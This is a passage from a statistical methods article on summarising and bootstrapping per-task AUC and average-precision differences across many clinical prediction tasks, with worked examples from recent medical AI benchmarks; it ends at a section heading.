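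In a separate test on diagnoses made in 2024, DT-Transformer beat the baseline on 80% of diseases. It did worse than age and sex alone at predicting death (0.693 against 0.716) and, on average, conditions of pregnancy and childbirth (0.672 against 0.704).

These gains are only a rough measure of what the medical history adds. A baseline that gave everyone in an age-sex group the same risk would have an AUC of 0.5 within that group. The baseline's AUC of 0.657 must therefore come from finer differences in age or from comparisons between groups.

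Steinfeldt and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring the gain over a baseline of age and sex without stratifying. They found gains on 1,115 of 1,414 endpoints (79%) in All of Us, an American cohort, without retraining the network, in addition to their UK Biobank results.

### One AUC over pooled predictions

Case mix can also inflate an AUC when researchers pool groups with different prevalences. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. Its AUC for metastatic disease was 0.61 among the myeloma patients, 0.64 among the ovarian cancer patients and 0.73 for both groups combined. One of the diagnoses counted as metastatic disease, secondary tumours in the respiratory and digestive organs, had a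 prevalence of 28% in ovarian cancer and 1% in myeloma. The model could therefore rank many pairs of patients correctly by recognising which cancer each patient had.

Some papers pool the predictions for all tasks into one list and compute a single AUC, often called the micro-AUC. This can reverse the order of two models. In the constructed example below, task X has three positives and one negative, and task Y has one positive and three negatives.

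| | Scores on task X | Scores on task Y | Mean of the two AUCs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | positives 0.30, negative 0.10 | positive 0.90, negatives 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Model B | everyone 0.75 | everyone 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model A orders patients perfectly within each task, but its scores for task Y are too high. Model B scores patients only by task, giving higher scores in task X because positives are more common there. A has the higher mean per-task AUC, but B has the higher pooled AUC.

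The pooled AUC depends mostly on comparisons between different tasks, which are seldom needed. With 1,000 tasks of the same size and prevalence, only one in 1,000 of the pooled pairs comes from a single task. The others might compare a person who developed gout with another person who did not develop asthma. A pooled AUC makes sense when someone will actually use one ranking for everything, such as a hospital that sends a nurse to the 50 highest risks of any kind each day. Even then, the scores must be comparable between tasks. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, point out that merging predictions from separately trained models assumes that each model's probabilities are accurate, which is often untrue.

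Ghinassi, Nguyen and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, summarized their results with the mean of per-task AUCs rather than the pooled AUC. They used four sets of questions to test methods for judging whether a model's answers are correct. Each of the four sets counted for a quarter of the mean, although the smallest had 250 questions and the largest had 1,480.

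### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are a choice too, and other weights can give the opposite answer. Suppose a new model gains 0.03 on each of 900 rare tasks with 50 positives, and loses 0.05 on each of 100 common tasks with 5,000 positives. The plain mean gain is:

(900 × 0.03 − 100 × 0.05) / 1,000 = +0.022

The rare tasks have 45,000 positives in total and the common ones 500,000. Weighting each task by its positives gives:

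(45,000 × 0.03 − 500,000 × 0.05) / 545,000 = −0.043

Both calculations are correct. The plain mean is the expected gain on a task drawn at random from the list. The weighted mean is the expected change in the share of negatives that score below a randomly chosen person with a positive label. A company that sells a tool for rare diseases would care more about the plain mean, and a health service that wants to help as many patients as possible would care more about the weighted mean.

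Statisticians who combine studies often weight each result by one over its squared standard error. When negatives are plentiful and AUCs are similar, this is nearly the same as weighting by the number of positives. The weighted mean is more precise than the plain mean, but the two estimate the same quantity only if the gain doesn't depend on task size. In the example, the gain does depend on size, and 100 of the 1,000 tasks get 92% of the weight. Weighting by the square root of the number of positives is a common-sense compromise and gives −0.012 there, but that number is harder to interpret.

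Weights can also reflect clinical importance. Berger and colleagues recommend that researchers agree as a community on a core set of medically important labels to emphasise, to limit cherry-picking. Researchers should choose any weights before they see the results, because they could otherwise use results like those in the table above to choose weights that give the average difference the sign they want.

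### Gains that depend on the kind of task

The later version of *EveryQuery* gives a real example of a gain that varies with prevalence. Chandak and colleagues compared their model with MEDS-EIC-AR, which simulates 20 futures per patient, on clinically chosen tasks from three datasets. The mean gain was 0.143 on MIMIC-IV (38 tasks), 0.127 at a large academic medical centre (100 tasks) and 0.016 on NWICU (27 tasks), where the 95% interval included zero.

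At the medical centre, the gain tended to be larger for rarer outcomes. The Spearman correlation between gain and prevalence, which compares how the tasks rank on each and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.61. It was −0.35 on MIMIC-IV and not significant on NWICU. For randomly generated tasks, the correlation was significant on all three datasets, ranging from −0.40 to −0.59.

The likely cause is that the rival model estimates risk from 20 simulated futures. An event with a 1% chance appears in none of them 82% of the time, so most patients tie at a score of zero. Suppose a model gives every positive a risk of 5% and every negative a risk of 1%. Ranking patients by those exact risks gives an AUC of 1, but estimating the risks from 20 simulations gives only about 0.75. With risks of 50% and 10%, the simulated estimates give more than 0.99. Simulating more futures should therefore reduce EveryQuery's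 advantage on rare outcomes, but it would take more computation.

Because of this pattern, EveryQuery's mean gain depends on how many rare outcomes the list contains. Here are the results for the five tasks that apply to all outpatients at the medical centre:

| Outcome | Prevalence | EveryQuery | MEDS-EIC-AR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit within 1 year | 73.0% | 0.543 | 0.720 | −0.177 |
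| Emergency visit within 1 year | 11.4% | 0.728 | 0.821 | −0.093 |
| Death within 5 years | 2.8% | 0.887 | 0.838 | +0.049 |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | 2.5% | 0.662 | 0.762 | −0.100 |
| Death within 1 year | 1.0% | 0.921 | 0.855 | +0.066 |

The mean gain on these five tasks is −0.051, although EveryQuery wins 94% of the 100 tasks at the same centre. Prevalence does not fully explain which tasks EveryQuery wins. It is worse at predicting all three kinds of visit and better at predicting death, even though the 30-day emergency visit is slightly rarer than death within five years.

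Pollet and McDermott measured how often such differences between tasks matter. They counted a *reversal* whenever two models' order on one task was the opposite of their order by mean AUC over the ten tasks in the same setting. On MIMIC-IV, the reversal rate was 8.3% for generated tasks and 15.2% for expert-written tasks. On NWICU, the rates were 10.9% and 16.7%.

They also divided the variation in each table of AUCs into three parts. The first comes from models that are better on every task, and the second from tasks that are easier for every model. The third, the *interaction*, comes from models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. For instance, BEHRT scores 0.907 on death within 90 days and 0.424 on circulatory failure, while ICU-XGBoost scores 0.839 and 0.882. In this two-by-two table, the interaction accounts for 44% of the variation.

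Over all 12 models and ten tasks, the interaction's share was 8% and 9% for the generated tasks on the two datasets, and 24% for the expert-written tasks on both. The interaction includes sampling noise because each model has only one AUC per task, and several expert-written tasks have fewer than 100 positives. Weak models make the interaction look smaller. BEHRT's mean AUC is 0.609 on the generated MIMIC-IV tasks, where every other model is above 0.82, and this gap greatly increases the share that comes from models.

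But some of the interaction is real. Six expert-written tasks, such as low sodium and readmission, appear in both datasets. The 12 models ranked more similarly on two versions of the same task than on different tasks from those six (average rank correlation 0.60 against 0.44, p = 0.02). Prediction horizon may also matter. On the generated NWICU tasks, MOTOR's advantage over MEDS-EIC-AR grew with the horizon (correlation 0.80). On MIMIC-IV the correlation was 0.48 and not significant.

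When the gain depends on a known property of the task, researchers can estimate the gain separately for each kind of task and weight the estimates by the mix a user expects. In the constructed example with 900 rare tasks and 100 common ones, the gain is 0.03 on rare tasks and −0.05 on common ones, so a hospital whose tasks are half rare and half common should expect a mean gain of 0.5 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.01.

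### Why average precision is harder to average

The AUC can be high on a rare outcome even when most flagged cases are false alarms, so many papers also report *average precision*. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. With cases ranked from highest score to lowest, average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive. It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, and some papers use the two names interchangeably.

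Average precision can separate models that the AUC cannot. On left bundle branch block, Berger and colleagues found that a network called CLOCS had a slightly higher AUC than a network with random, untrained weights (0.984 against 0.973) but a much lower average precision (0.676 against 0.880).

But a given average precision means different things at different prevalences. Guo, Kiryluk and Wang (2024), in *PheW2P2V*, note that a random classifier's value equals the prevalence, unlike its AUC. Boyd and colleagues showed that there is also a lowest possible value, which a model gets even if it ranks every negative above every positive. For the area under the curve at prevalence π, the minimum is:

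1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.31 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.03 at 5%. Their example is a film database in which one task is to predict a person's gender (prevalence about 50%) and another is to predict genre (about 5%). An area of 0.40 is worse than guessing on the first task and fairly good on the second, but a plain mean counts it the same for both.

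Changing only the test set can change the score a lot. In another of their experiments, a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives scored 0.851 on a test set with the same balance and 0.330 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives for each positive.

Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum and dividing by one minus the minimum, so that scores on every task range from 0 to 1. On six tasks from the film database, this lowered the mean from 0.733 to 0.680. They acknowledge that the rescaled score still depends on prevalence, though less. Lübberstedt and colleagues divide average precision by prevalence, which gives a random model a value of about 1. The largest possible value is then 3.3 at a prevalence of 30% and 100 at 1%, so rare tasks can dominate the mean. Ratios for rare diagnoses are also imprecise. On the full test set, the ratio for myelodysplastic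 syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, was 6.1, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 15.1.

Average precision is therefore better reported within narrow bands of prevalence than as one overall mean. Guo and colleagues sorted 942 diagnoses by prevalence into groups of about 300 and gave the median and quartiles for each. Their method's largest improvements were on the rarest diagnoses.

### Medians, distributions and results by type of task

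The median per-task difference is less sensitive than the mean to a few noisy labels, but for the same reason it can miss real losses. In the example with 900 small gains and 100 losses, the median stays at +0.03 if the losses grow from 0.05 to 0.30, while the mean falls from +0.022 to −0.003.

The difference between two models' median AUCs can differ from the median of their per-task differences, even in sign, whereas for means the two are always equal. Suppose model A scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 on three tasks and model B scores 0.82, 0.72 and 0.70. A's median AUC is 0.80 and B's is 0.72, which puts A ahead by 0.08. But the median per-task difference is −0.02, because B scores 0.02 higher on two of the three tasks. The gains of DT-Transformer over its baseline appear to be differences between medians, so they don't describe the gain on a typical disease.

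Neither average can show that two models are good at different things. On the ten expert-written MIMIC-IV tasks, ICU-XGBoost has a mean AUC of 0.805. The figure for MOTOR-LP, which fits a simple linear model to the output of the pre-trained MOTOR network, is 0.808. The median difference is also close to zero, and each model wins five tasks. Grouping the tasks gives a different picture:

| Type of task | Tasks | ICU-XGBoost minus MOTOR-LP |
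|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood results | high white cell count, low sodium, low platelets | +0.065, +0.054, +0.100 |
| Leaving hospital and afterwards | discharge, readmission, death after discharge | −0.071, −0.100, −0.068 |
| Organ failure and ventilation | kidney injury, respiratory failure, circulatory failure, ventilation | +0.003, −0.007, +0.003, −0.012 |

The first six tasks each have at least 464 cases in the smaller class, and by the 1982 formula every gap is more than three standard errors. The pattern holds only partly on NWICU. ICU-XGBoost has an even larger lead on the three blood results, at 0.14 to 0.21, and still trails by 0.09 on readmission, but it is level on discharge and slightly ahead on death.

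A hospital that wanted to predict abnormal blood results would lose a lot by treating these models as equal. The most useful addition to a mean gain is therefore a plot of every per-task difference, with the tasks sorted by type or prevalence. A histogram would show that the differences range from −0.10 to +0.10, but not which tasks are at each end.

Task groups, like weights, need to be fixed in advance. With ten tasks and enough ways to divide them, some division will show a striking pattern by chance. Prevalence, prediction horizon and clinical category are natural ways to group tasks, and a pattern is much more convincing if it also appears in a second dataset.

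### The case for the plain mean

Despite these problems, the plain mean gain is a sensible headline number. It has a simple interpretation and no settings to adjust after the results are in. It is also paired, so a task that is hard for both models does not favour either.

The order of models by plain mean also tends to hold elsewhere. Agreement between settings is 76% to 92%, and Pollet and McDermott's reversal rates imply that the model with the higher mean also wins on 83% to 92% of individual tasks. The plain mean will therefore rarely mislead researchers badly when they are choosing which of several quite different methods to develop further. Weighted means and transformed scales may suit a particular user better, but each adds a decision that readers have to check.

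This defence is weaker for models that are close together, because much of the agreement comes from pairs with very different means. On the generated MIMIC-IV tasks, MEDS-Tab-large and the fully fine-tuned version of MOTOR tie for first with a mean AUC of 0.951. On the expert-written NWICU tasks, MEDS-Tab-large has 0.818 and MOTOR has 0.723.

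## Bootstrap intervals for the mean gain

A mean gain of 0.027 over ten tasks is strong evidence if every task shows a gain of about that size, and weaker if two tasks supply half of it. The usual way to get an interval that reflects this is the *task bootstrap*. It starts from one per-task difference for each of N tasks:

1. Draw N tasks at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
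2. Average the per-task differences of the drawn tasks. This average is one *replicate* of the mean gain.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
4. Sort the replicates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

For example, MEDS-Tab-large beats MEDS-EIC-AR on all ten of Pollet and McDermott's expert-written MIMIC-IV tasks, by 0.077, 0.056, 0.026, 0.025, 0.023, 0.022, 0.016, 0.012, 0.010 and 0.007. The mean gain is 0.027, and the task bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.016 to 0.042.

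The first step draws tasks and keeps both models' AUCs for each one. If the analyst drew ten tasks for one model and a separate ten for the other, the replicates would also vary with the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The interval would then run from about −0.02 to 0.07, which includes zero even though one model had the higher AUC on every task.

### Comparison with the t-interval

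The textbook interval for a mean needs no resampling:

mean ± t × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences, and t comes from Student's distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example s is 0.022 and t is 2.26, so the interval is 0.011 to 0.043.

The bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower than the t-interval. Its standard error uses a variance that divides by N instead of N − 1, and its percentiles correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96 instead of 2.26. The t-interval is wider because ten differences are too few to estimate s precisely, so the bootstrap interval's narrowness is not an advantage with ten tasks.

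The gap shrinks quickly, to under 2% with 100 tasks and about 0.1% with 1,741. If the gains on 1,741 endpoints had a standard deviation of 0.03, both methods would give the mean gain plus or minus 0.0014. For a study of that size, the t-interval is as good as the bootstrap and takes one line of code. The bootstrap is still useful for summaries that have no simple formula, such as the median difference or the win rate.

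### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The interval in step 4 is the *percentile* interval. Software often offers two alternatives. The *basic* interval reflects the percentiles around the estimate, so its lower end is twice the mean minus the 97.5th percentile. The *BCa* interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) still reads its ends off the sorted replicates, but at adjusted percentiles:

adjusted percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

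where z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of replicates that fall below the original mean, and is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration a measures skewness. The software calculates it by leaving out one task at a time and recording how far the mean moves.

In the ten-task example, two large gains skew the differences to the right, and both z₀ and a are about 0.07. BCa therefore uses roughly the 5.6th and 99.3rd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

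| Method | 95% interval for the mean gain |
|---|---|
| t-interval | 0.011 to 0.043 |
| Percentile | 0.016 to 0.042 |
| Basic | 0.013 to 0.039 |
| BCa | 0.017 to 0.046 |

The percentile and BCa intervals differ when there are few tasks and the paired AUC differences are skewed. The skewness of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so with thousands of tasks the two intervals are nearly identical unless a handful of tasks have enormous gains.

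The choice of method matters much more for the median. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared these methods on results from real medical imaging models. BCa did very well for means, but for medians its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, got worse as the sample grew. They attribute this to the leave-one-out step, because removing a single observation can leave a median unchanged. The percentile interval was reliable in almost every setting, and the basic interval was almost always the least reliable of the three. BCa is the default in Python's SciPy library, so the percentile method is a better choice than the default for bootstrapping a median per-task difference there.

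SciPy also draws 9,999 resamples by default, which is plenty. Drawing more makes the percentiles vary less between runs but adds no information about the models.

### Other tasks or other patients

The task bootstrap treats the tasks as a sample, so its interval is for the mean gain across similar tasks. The patient bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed and resamples the test patients, so its interval is for the mean gain on the same tasks with other patients. The widths of the two intervals can differ several-fold for the same table of AUCs.

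ICU-XGBoost and MOTOR-LP, for instance, have a mean difference of −0.003 on the ten expert-written MIMIC-IV tasks, although they differ by up to 0.10 in either direction on single tasks. The t-interval over tasks is −0.049 to 0.042, so either model could easily be ahead by several hundredths on another ten tasks of this kind.

The noise from sampling patients is much smaller in that mean. Using the 1982 formula for the standard error of an AUC, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' AUCs and independent errors across tasks, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.005 and the interval is −0.014 to 0.007. The two models are therefore nearly equal on average over these ten tasks, but either could be well ahead on other tasks.

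Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, used the patient bootstrap to compare their electrocardiogram network with four others. Some patients had several recordings, so they resampled patients and kept each patient's recordings together. They drew 2,000 resamples within each dataset and used the same resamples for every label and model. To compare averages over labels, they computed each model's mean AUC in each resample, took the difference between models, and called it significant if the 95% percentile interval of these differences excluded zero.

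On 98 labels, their network had a mean AUC of 0.936, significantly higher than the 0.915 of the strongest rival, ECGFounder. This result applies to the same 98 labels in other patients from the same hospitals. It does not account for how the gain might change with different labels.

Their results for single labels show how much the number of positives affects whether a difference is significant. For right ventricular hypertrophy, with 12 positive recordings, their network scored 0.912 and a version trained only on cardiologists' reports scored 0.954, but the difference was not significant. For weak pumping of the left ventricle, with 962 positives, a difference of 0.013 between the same two networks was significant.

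### Resampling patients and tasks together

A claim about other tasks and other patients needs both kinds of resampling. In this two-level version, each round makes one draw of patients for all tasks and models, followed by one draw of tasks:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw P patients with replacement        # one draw for everything
    for each task t:
        cases = all cases of the drawn patients in task t,
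                repeated as often as the patient was drawn
        d[t]  = AUC(model A, cases) - AUC(model B, cases)
    draw N tasks with replacement
    replicate = average of d[t] over the drawn tasks
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates
```

The shared draw matters because the tasks usually share test patients. If the test set happens to contain many patients whose records suit model A, A will look better on hundreds of tasks. A separate patient draw for each task would treat these errors as independent, so they would wrongly average out.

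Pollet and McDermott used this design, redrawing the ten tasks in each setting with each of their 2,000 patient draws. They applied it to their measures of how well model rankings agree, so every round recomputed the whole ranking from the drawn tasks. Their intervals assume that the tasks within a setting are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes one task from the others. This assumption is natural for tasks that a computer drew at random, but harder to defend for ten expert-written tasks chosen to cover different specialties and horizons.

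As a constructed example, suppose the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.02. The choice of test patients adds two errors to the measured gain on each task, one with a standard deviation of 0.03 that is independent across tasks and one with a standard deviation of 0.005 that all tasks share. The table gives the standard error of the mean gain that each of the three designs would give on average.

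| Design | 100 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resample tasks only | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
| Resample patients only | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Resample both | 0.0075 | 0.0052 |
| True value, for new tasks and new patients | 0.0062 | 0.0051 |

With 2,000 tasks, the task bootstrap gives a standard error about six times too small. The shared error shifts every per-task difference by the same amount, so it does not add to the spread between tasks. Resampling groups of related tasks can help when diseases overlap, but it would not detect the shared error either.

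With 100 tasks, resampling both tasks and patients overstates the standard error by about 20%. The observed differences already include task-specific patient noise. Redrawing the patients adds this noise again, with double the variance because some tasks are drawn more than once. The total variance from patient noise is therefore three times what it should be.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derived the same factor of three for tables such as customers by films, with rows and columns resampled independently. McCullagh had already proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for such tables. Owen's method is only mildly conservative when the rows and columns account for most of the variance. In the worst case, the standard error is up to 1.7 times too large. This happens when there is little real variation between tasks and a lot of noise in each cell, as when every task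 has only a handful of positives. Owen notes that the excess variance could be estimated and subtracted, but the corrected variance can be negative, so a slightly wide interval may be the better choice.

Resampling patients can also leave a rare task with no positives, which makes its AUC undefined. This happens in about 37% of resamples if the task has one positive patient and about 5% if it has three. Lewis and colleagues accept fewer usable resamples for such labels. When averaging over tasks, dropping the undefined task from a resample changes the mix of tasks, and discarding the whole resample favours those that contain the rare positives.

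Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, use random weights instead of resampling. They give each row and each column an independent weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and weight each cell by the product of the two. Exponential weights are never zero, so every positive stays in every round. Even so, the interval for a task with one positive is still misleadingly narrow.

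### Training runs

All of these designs hold the trained models fixed, so a comparison of methods needs repeated training runs as well.

If a researcher trains a separate model for each task, the task bootstrap captures some of the chance variation in training, because a lucky run affects only one per-task difference and adds to the spread between tasks. But Lewis and colleagues pre-trained one network and then fitted a simple classifier to its outputs for each label. Chance variation in the pre-training affects all 98 labels, and resampling patients or labels would not reveal it.

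Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, repeated some of the training. They continued the pre-training of two networks, MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO, on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, and ran each classification experiment three times. For training sets of up to 100,000 images, each run used a different pre-trained network. For one million and 3.5 million images, all three runs used the same one, so only the final classifier varied. They averaged the three runs in each bootstrap round, which reduces the noise from training, but the interval does not account for the noise that remains.

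Resampling the runs would include the variation between them, but three runs are too few to do this well. With three values, the bootstrap variance of the mean is on average a third too small, for the same reason as with ten tasks, which makes the standard error about 18% too small. The estimate is also very unstable. Runs would be a third factor alongside patients and tasks, and Owen and Eckles show that with three factors, the bootstrap variance can count the noise specific to one combination of all three up to seven times. Reporting the mean gain for each run separately is probably clearer.

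### Pooling the replicates of all tasks

A common mistake occurs when combining the tasks after resampling. Ilse and colleagues resampled each task's test set 500 times, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives fixed, and recorded the difference between the two models in each round. They used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the AUC, but the same argument applies. For a single task, they correctly took percentiles of its 500 differences. For the overall comparison, they pooled the differences from all tasks and took the mean and percentiles of the pool. The mean of the pool is the mean gain, but its percentiles are not an interval for the mean gain.

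Suppose there are two tasks. Model A gains 0.05 on task X and loses 0.03 on task Y, and each difference has a standard error of 0.005. The first three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Task X | Task Y | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | −0.030 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.046 | −0.028 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.051 | −0.037 | 0.007 |

The correct interval for these two tasks uses the last column, where the values cluster around 0.01. It runs from about 0.003 to 0.017, so A is slightly better on average. The pool contains the values in the two middle columns, half of them near 0.05 and half near −0.03. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about −0.038 and 0.058. That range shows how much the gain differs between X and Y, and it would be almost as wide even if each task had a million patients.

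Adding tasks doesn't help either, because the variance of the pool is the variance of the gains between tasks plus the average sampling variance within a task, and neither shrinks as N grows. The variance of the mean gain does shrink, roughly in proportion to 1/N.

Ilse and colleagues found that continued pre-training on 3.5 million images and their reports improved MedImageInsight on all 20 chest X-ray tasks, by 1.0 (pleural effusion) to 6.7 (rib fracture) points out of 100. The mean gain is 2.6 points, with a t-interval over the tasks of 1.9 to 3.2. If the bootstrap replicates from all 20 tasks were pooled, each task would supply 5% of the values, so the lowest 2.5% would be about half of the replicates for the task with the smallest gain. The pooled interval would therefore run from about the smallest gain (1.0) to the largest (6.7).

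This mistake makes real gains look uncertain. With fewer than 20 tasks, a single task on which a model loses puts at least 2.5% of the pool below zero, however precisely the study measures the mean. This may explain one of the null results. On 11 tasks of detecting tubes and lines in X-rays, Ilse and colleagues found no significant difference in the average between any two of three pre-training methods. One of the methods, MedImageInsight with extra labels, trails RAD-DINO by 1.1 points on the intra-aortic balloon pump. That task supplies one eleventh of the pool, and more than half of its replicates should favour RAD-DINO. At least 4.5% of the pool then favours RAD-DINO, so the pooled interval cannot show MedImageInsight clearly ahead, however well it does on the other ten tasks.

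The remedy is to average the gains across tasks within each bootstrap round, using the same patients in every task, and then take percentiles, as Lewis and colleagues did. If the rounds for different tasks draw different patients, as seems to be the case in the X-ray study, the resulting interval ignores the patient sampling error that the tasks share. Percentiles of the pooled gains can describe how gains vary, as long as they aren't labeled a confidence interval for the mean.

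The opposite mistake is to stack the predictions for all patients and tasks in one list and resample its rows. This treats a patient with 1,000 tasks as 1,000 different people and understates the variance that comes from patients by a factor of about 1,000. For 100 million Netflix film ratings, Owen calculated that resampling single ratings understated the variance from films by a factor of about 56,000 and the variance from customers by a factor of about 650.

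### How often the intervals contain the true value

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies. Researchers can check this only in simulations, where they know the true value. André and colleagues took the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results. They treated that distribution as the truth, drew up to 10,000 samples from it at each sample size, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true value.

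Their mean Dice score over n images is the closest match to a mean gain over N tasks. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one. With ten images, the t-interval contained the true mean 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap intervals did so 88% to 89% of the time. By 50 images, BCa was as reliable as the t-interval, and the percentile interval was nearly as reliable. Across their outline measures, skewness explained about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%.

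Per-task differences can be very skewed. Suppose a new model gains 0.20 on 5% of tasks and nothing on the rest, so the true mean gain is 0.01. A sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of including no tasks with a gain. Every difference and every bootstrap replicate is then zero, so the interval has zero width and misses the true mean. Coverage therefore can't exceed 64% with any bootstrap method. With 100 tasks, the chance of sampling no tasks with a gain falls to 0.6%.

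Metrics that average over classes also need more test cases, because they depend heavily on the rare classes. In the simulations of André and colleagues, the interval for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 cases, while balanced accuracy, which averages over classes, needed about three times as many. With 50 cases, 18 of the 23 worst coverage failures for balanced accuracy were on imbalanced datasets.

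An interval with correct coverage can still be too wide to be useful. For balanced accuracy, about 1,000 cases were typically needed to get an interval 0.05 wide, and for the AUC averaged over classes even 1,000 were not enough. These figures are for one model's performance, and a paired difference usually needs fewer cases.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) covers the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of positives caught. At a prevalence of 10%, percentile intervals rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 cases (3 to 10 positives), and coverage was often still below 95% with 100 to 300 cases. A bootstrap that adds a small pseudo-count almost always had 95% coverage. André and colleagues found that the percentile and BCa intervals converged slowly for average precision averaged over classes, and that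 the basic interval did better. This was the only such exception in their study. They suggest that the usual estimate of average precision is biased upwards in small samples.

For the mean gain itself, the t-interval is the safer choice below about 50 tasks, and above that the method matters less than the choice of what to resample. The number of tasks needed for a given precision follows from the spread of the differences. For an interval of plus or minus h, it is about:

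N = (1.96 × s / h)²

Estimating the mean gain to within 0.005 would take about 76 tasks for MEDS-Tab-large against MEDS-EIC-AR, where s is 0.022, and about 630 for ICU-XGBoost against MOTOR-LP, where s is 0.064. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent.

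## Correlation between tasks

A study with 2,000 tasks seldom has 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. When the AUC difference on one task is too high by chance, the differences on other tasks are usually too high as well, so averaging removes less of the error than it would if the tasks were independent.

### Where the correlation comes from

Tasks in one table usually share test patients, as the 1,741 endpoints in UK Biobank do, and often a trained model too. Steinfeldt and colleagues used one network to predict every endpoint at once, so a lucky training run can improve results on hundreds of them. They trained 22 copies, each on 21 of the 22 recruitment centres, and tested each copy on the centre left out. This averages out some of that luck, but any two copies share most of their training data.

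Outcomes can also overlap. Of the 100 tasks that Chandak and colleagues used at one medical centre, 59 concern patients with type 2 diabetes, 36 concern patients with heart failure and 5 apply to all outpatients. Ten of the heart-failure tasks are to predict whether the patient will enter hospital within a year. Nine of these add the condition that the patient does not receive a certain drug in the next 30 days, each with a different drug code. All nine have a prevalence of 22.2% and an AUC of 0.741 for EveryQuery and 0.697 for its rival. The tenth differs by 0.001 in one AUC, so the table contains nearly the same result ten times.

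Related diagnosis codes have a similar effect. For example, the heart-failure tasks include stage 3 chronic kidney disease (code N18.3) and three of its subdivisions (N18.30, N18.31 and N18.32). Predicting the same event over several horizons also has this effect. On MIMIC-IV, the study has separate tasks for death within 3, 28, 90 and 365 days, and everyone who dies within 28 days is also a positive at 90 and 365 days. EveryQuery's gains on the four tasks are 0.106, 0.103, 0.102 and 0.104.

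Tasks with similar definitions can still have different gains. Two NWICU tasks involve predicting a low result on the same blood test, recorded in different units. EveryQuery loses by 0.019 AUC on one and wins by 0.023 on the other.

### The variance of a correlated mean

Suppose that each of N per-task differences has variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. This is the correlation that would appear if researchers repeated the whole study many times with new patients and new training runs. The variance of the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean gain:

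Var(mean) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent tasks, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the *variance inflation*, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The *effective number of tasks* is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The table shows how the evidence for a mean gain of 0.001 weakens as ρ rises, in a hypothetical study of 2,000 tasks whose per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. The z column is the mean gain divided by its standard error.

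| ρ | Standard error | z | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00045 | 2.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00077 | 1.3 | 667 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.2 | 10 |

If the tasks are independent, the gain is significant (p = 0.03). A correlation of 0.01 between tasks, far too small to notice in a scatter plot of two tasks, raises the p-value to 0.63. Adding tasks would not make the gain significant, because the effective number of tasks, N_eff, cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, N_eff is under 100 even for 20,000 tasks.

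Correlations vary between pairs of tasks, but if the variances are equal, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs. For example, 2,000 tasks might form 100 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family and none between families. The average correlation is only 0.0019, but it reduces the effective number of tasks from 2,000 to 417.

*BenchScope* (2026) recommends a different measure, the effective dimension of a benchmark, which is calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues show how much of the variation lies along each separate direction. One common formula divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. For the 2,000 tasks with a correlation of 0.01, it gives about 1,670, while the effective number of tasks, N_eff, is 95. The effective dimension is useful for judging how varied a benchmark is, but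 it can't replace N_eff in a standard error.

### Why the bootstrap and the Wilcoxon test miss it

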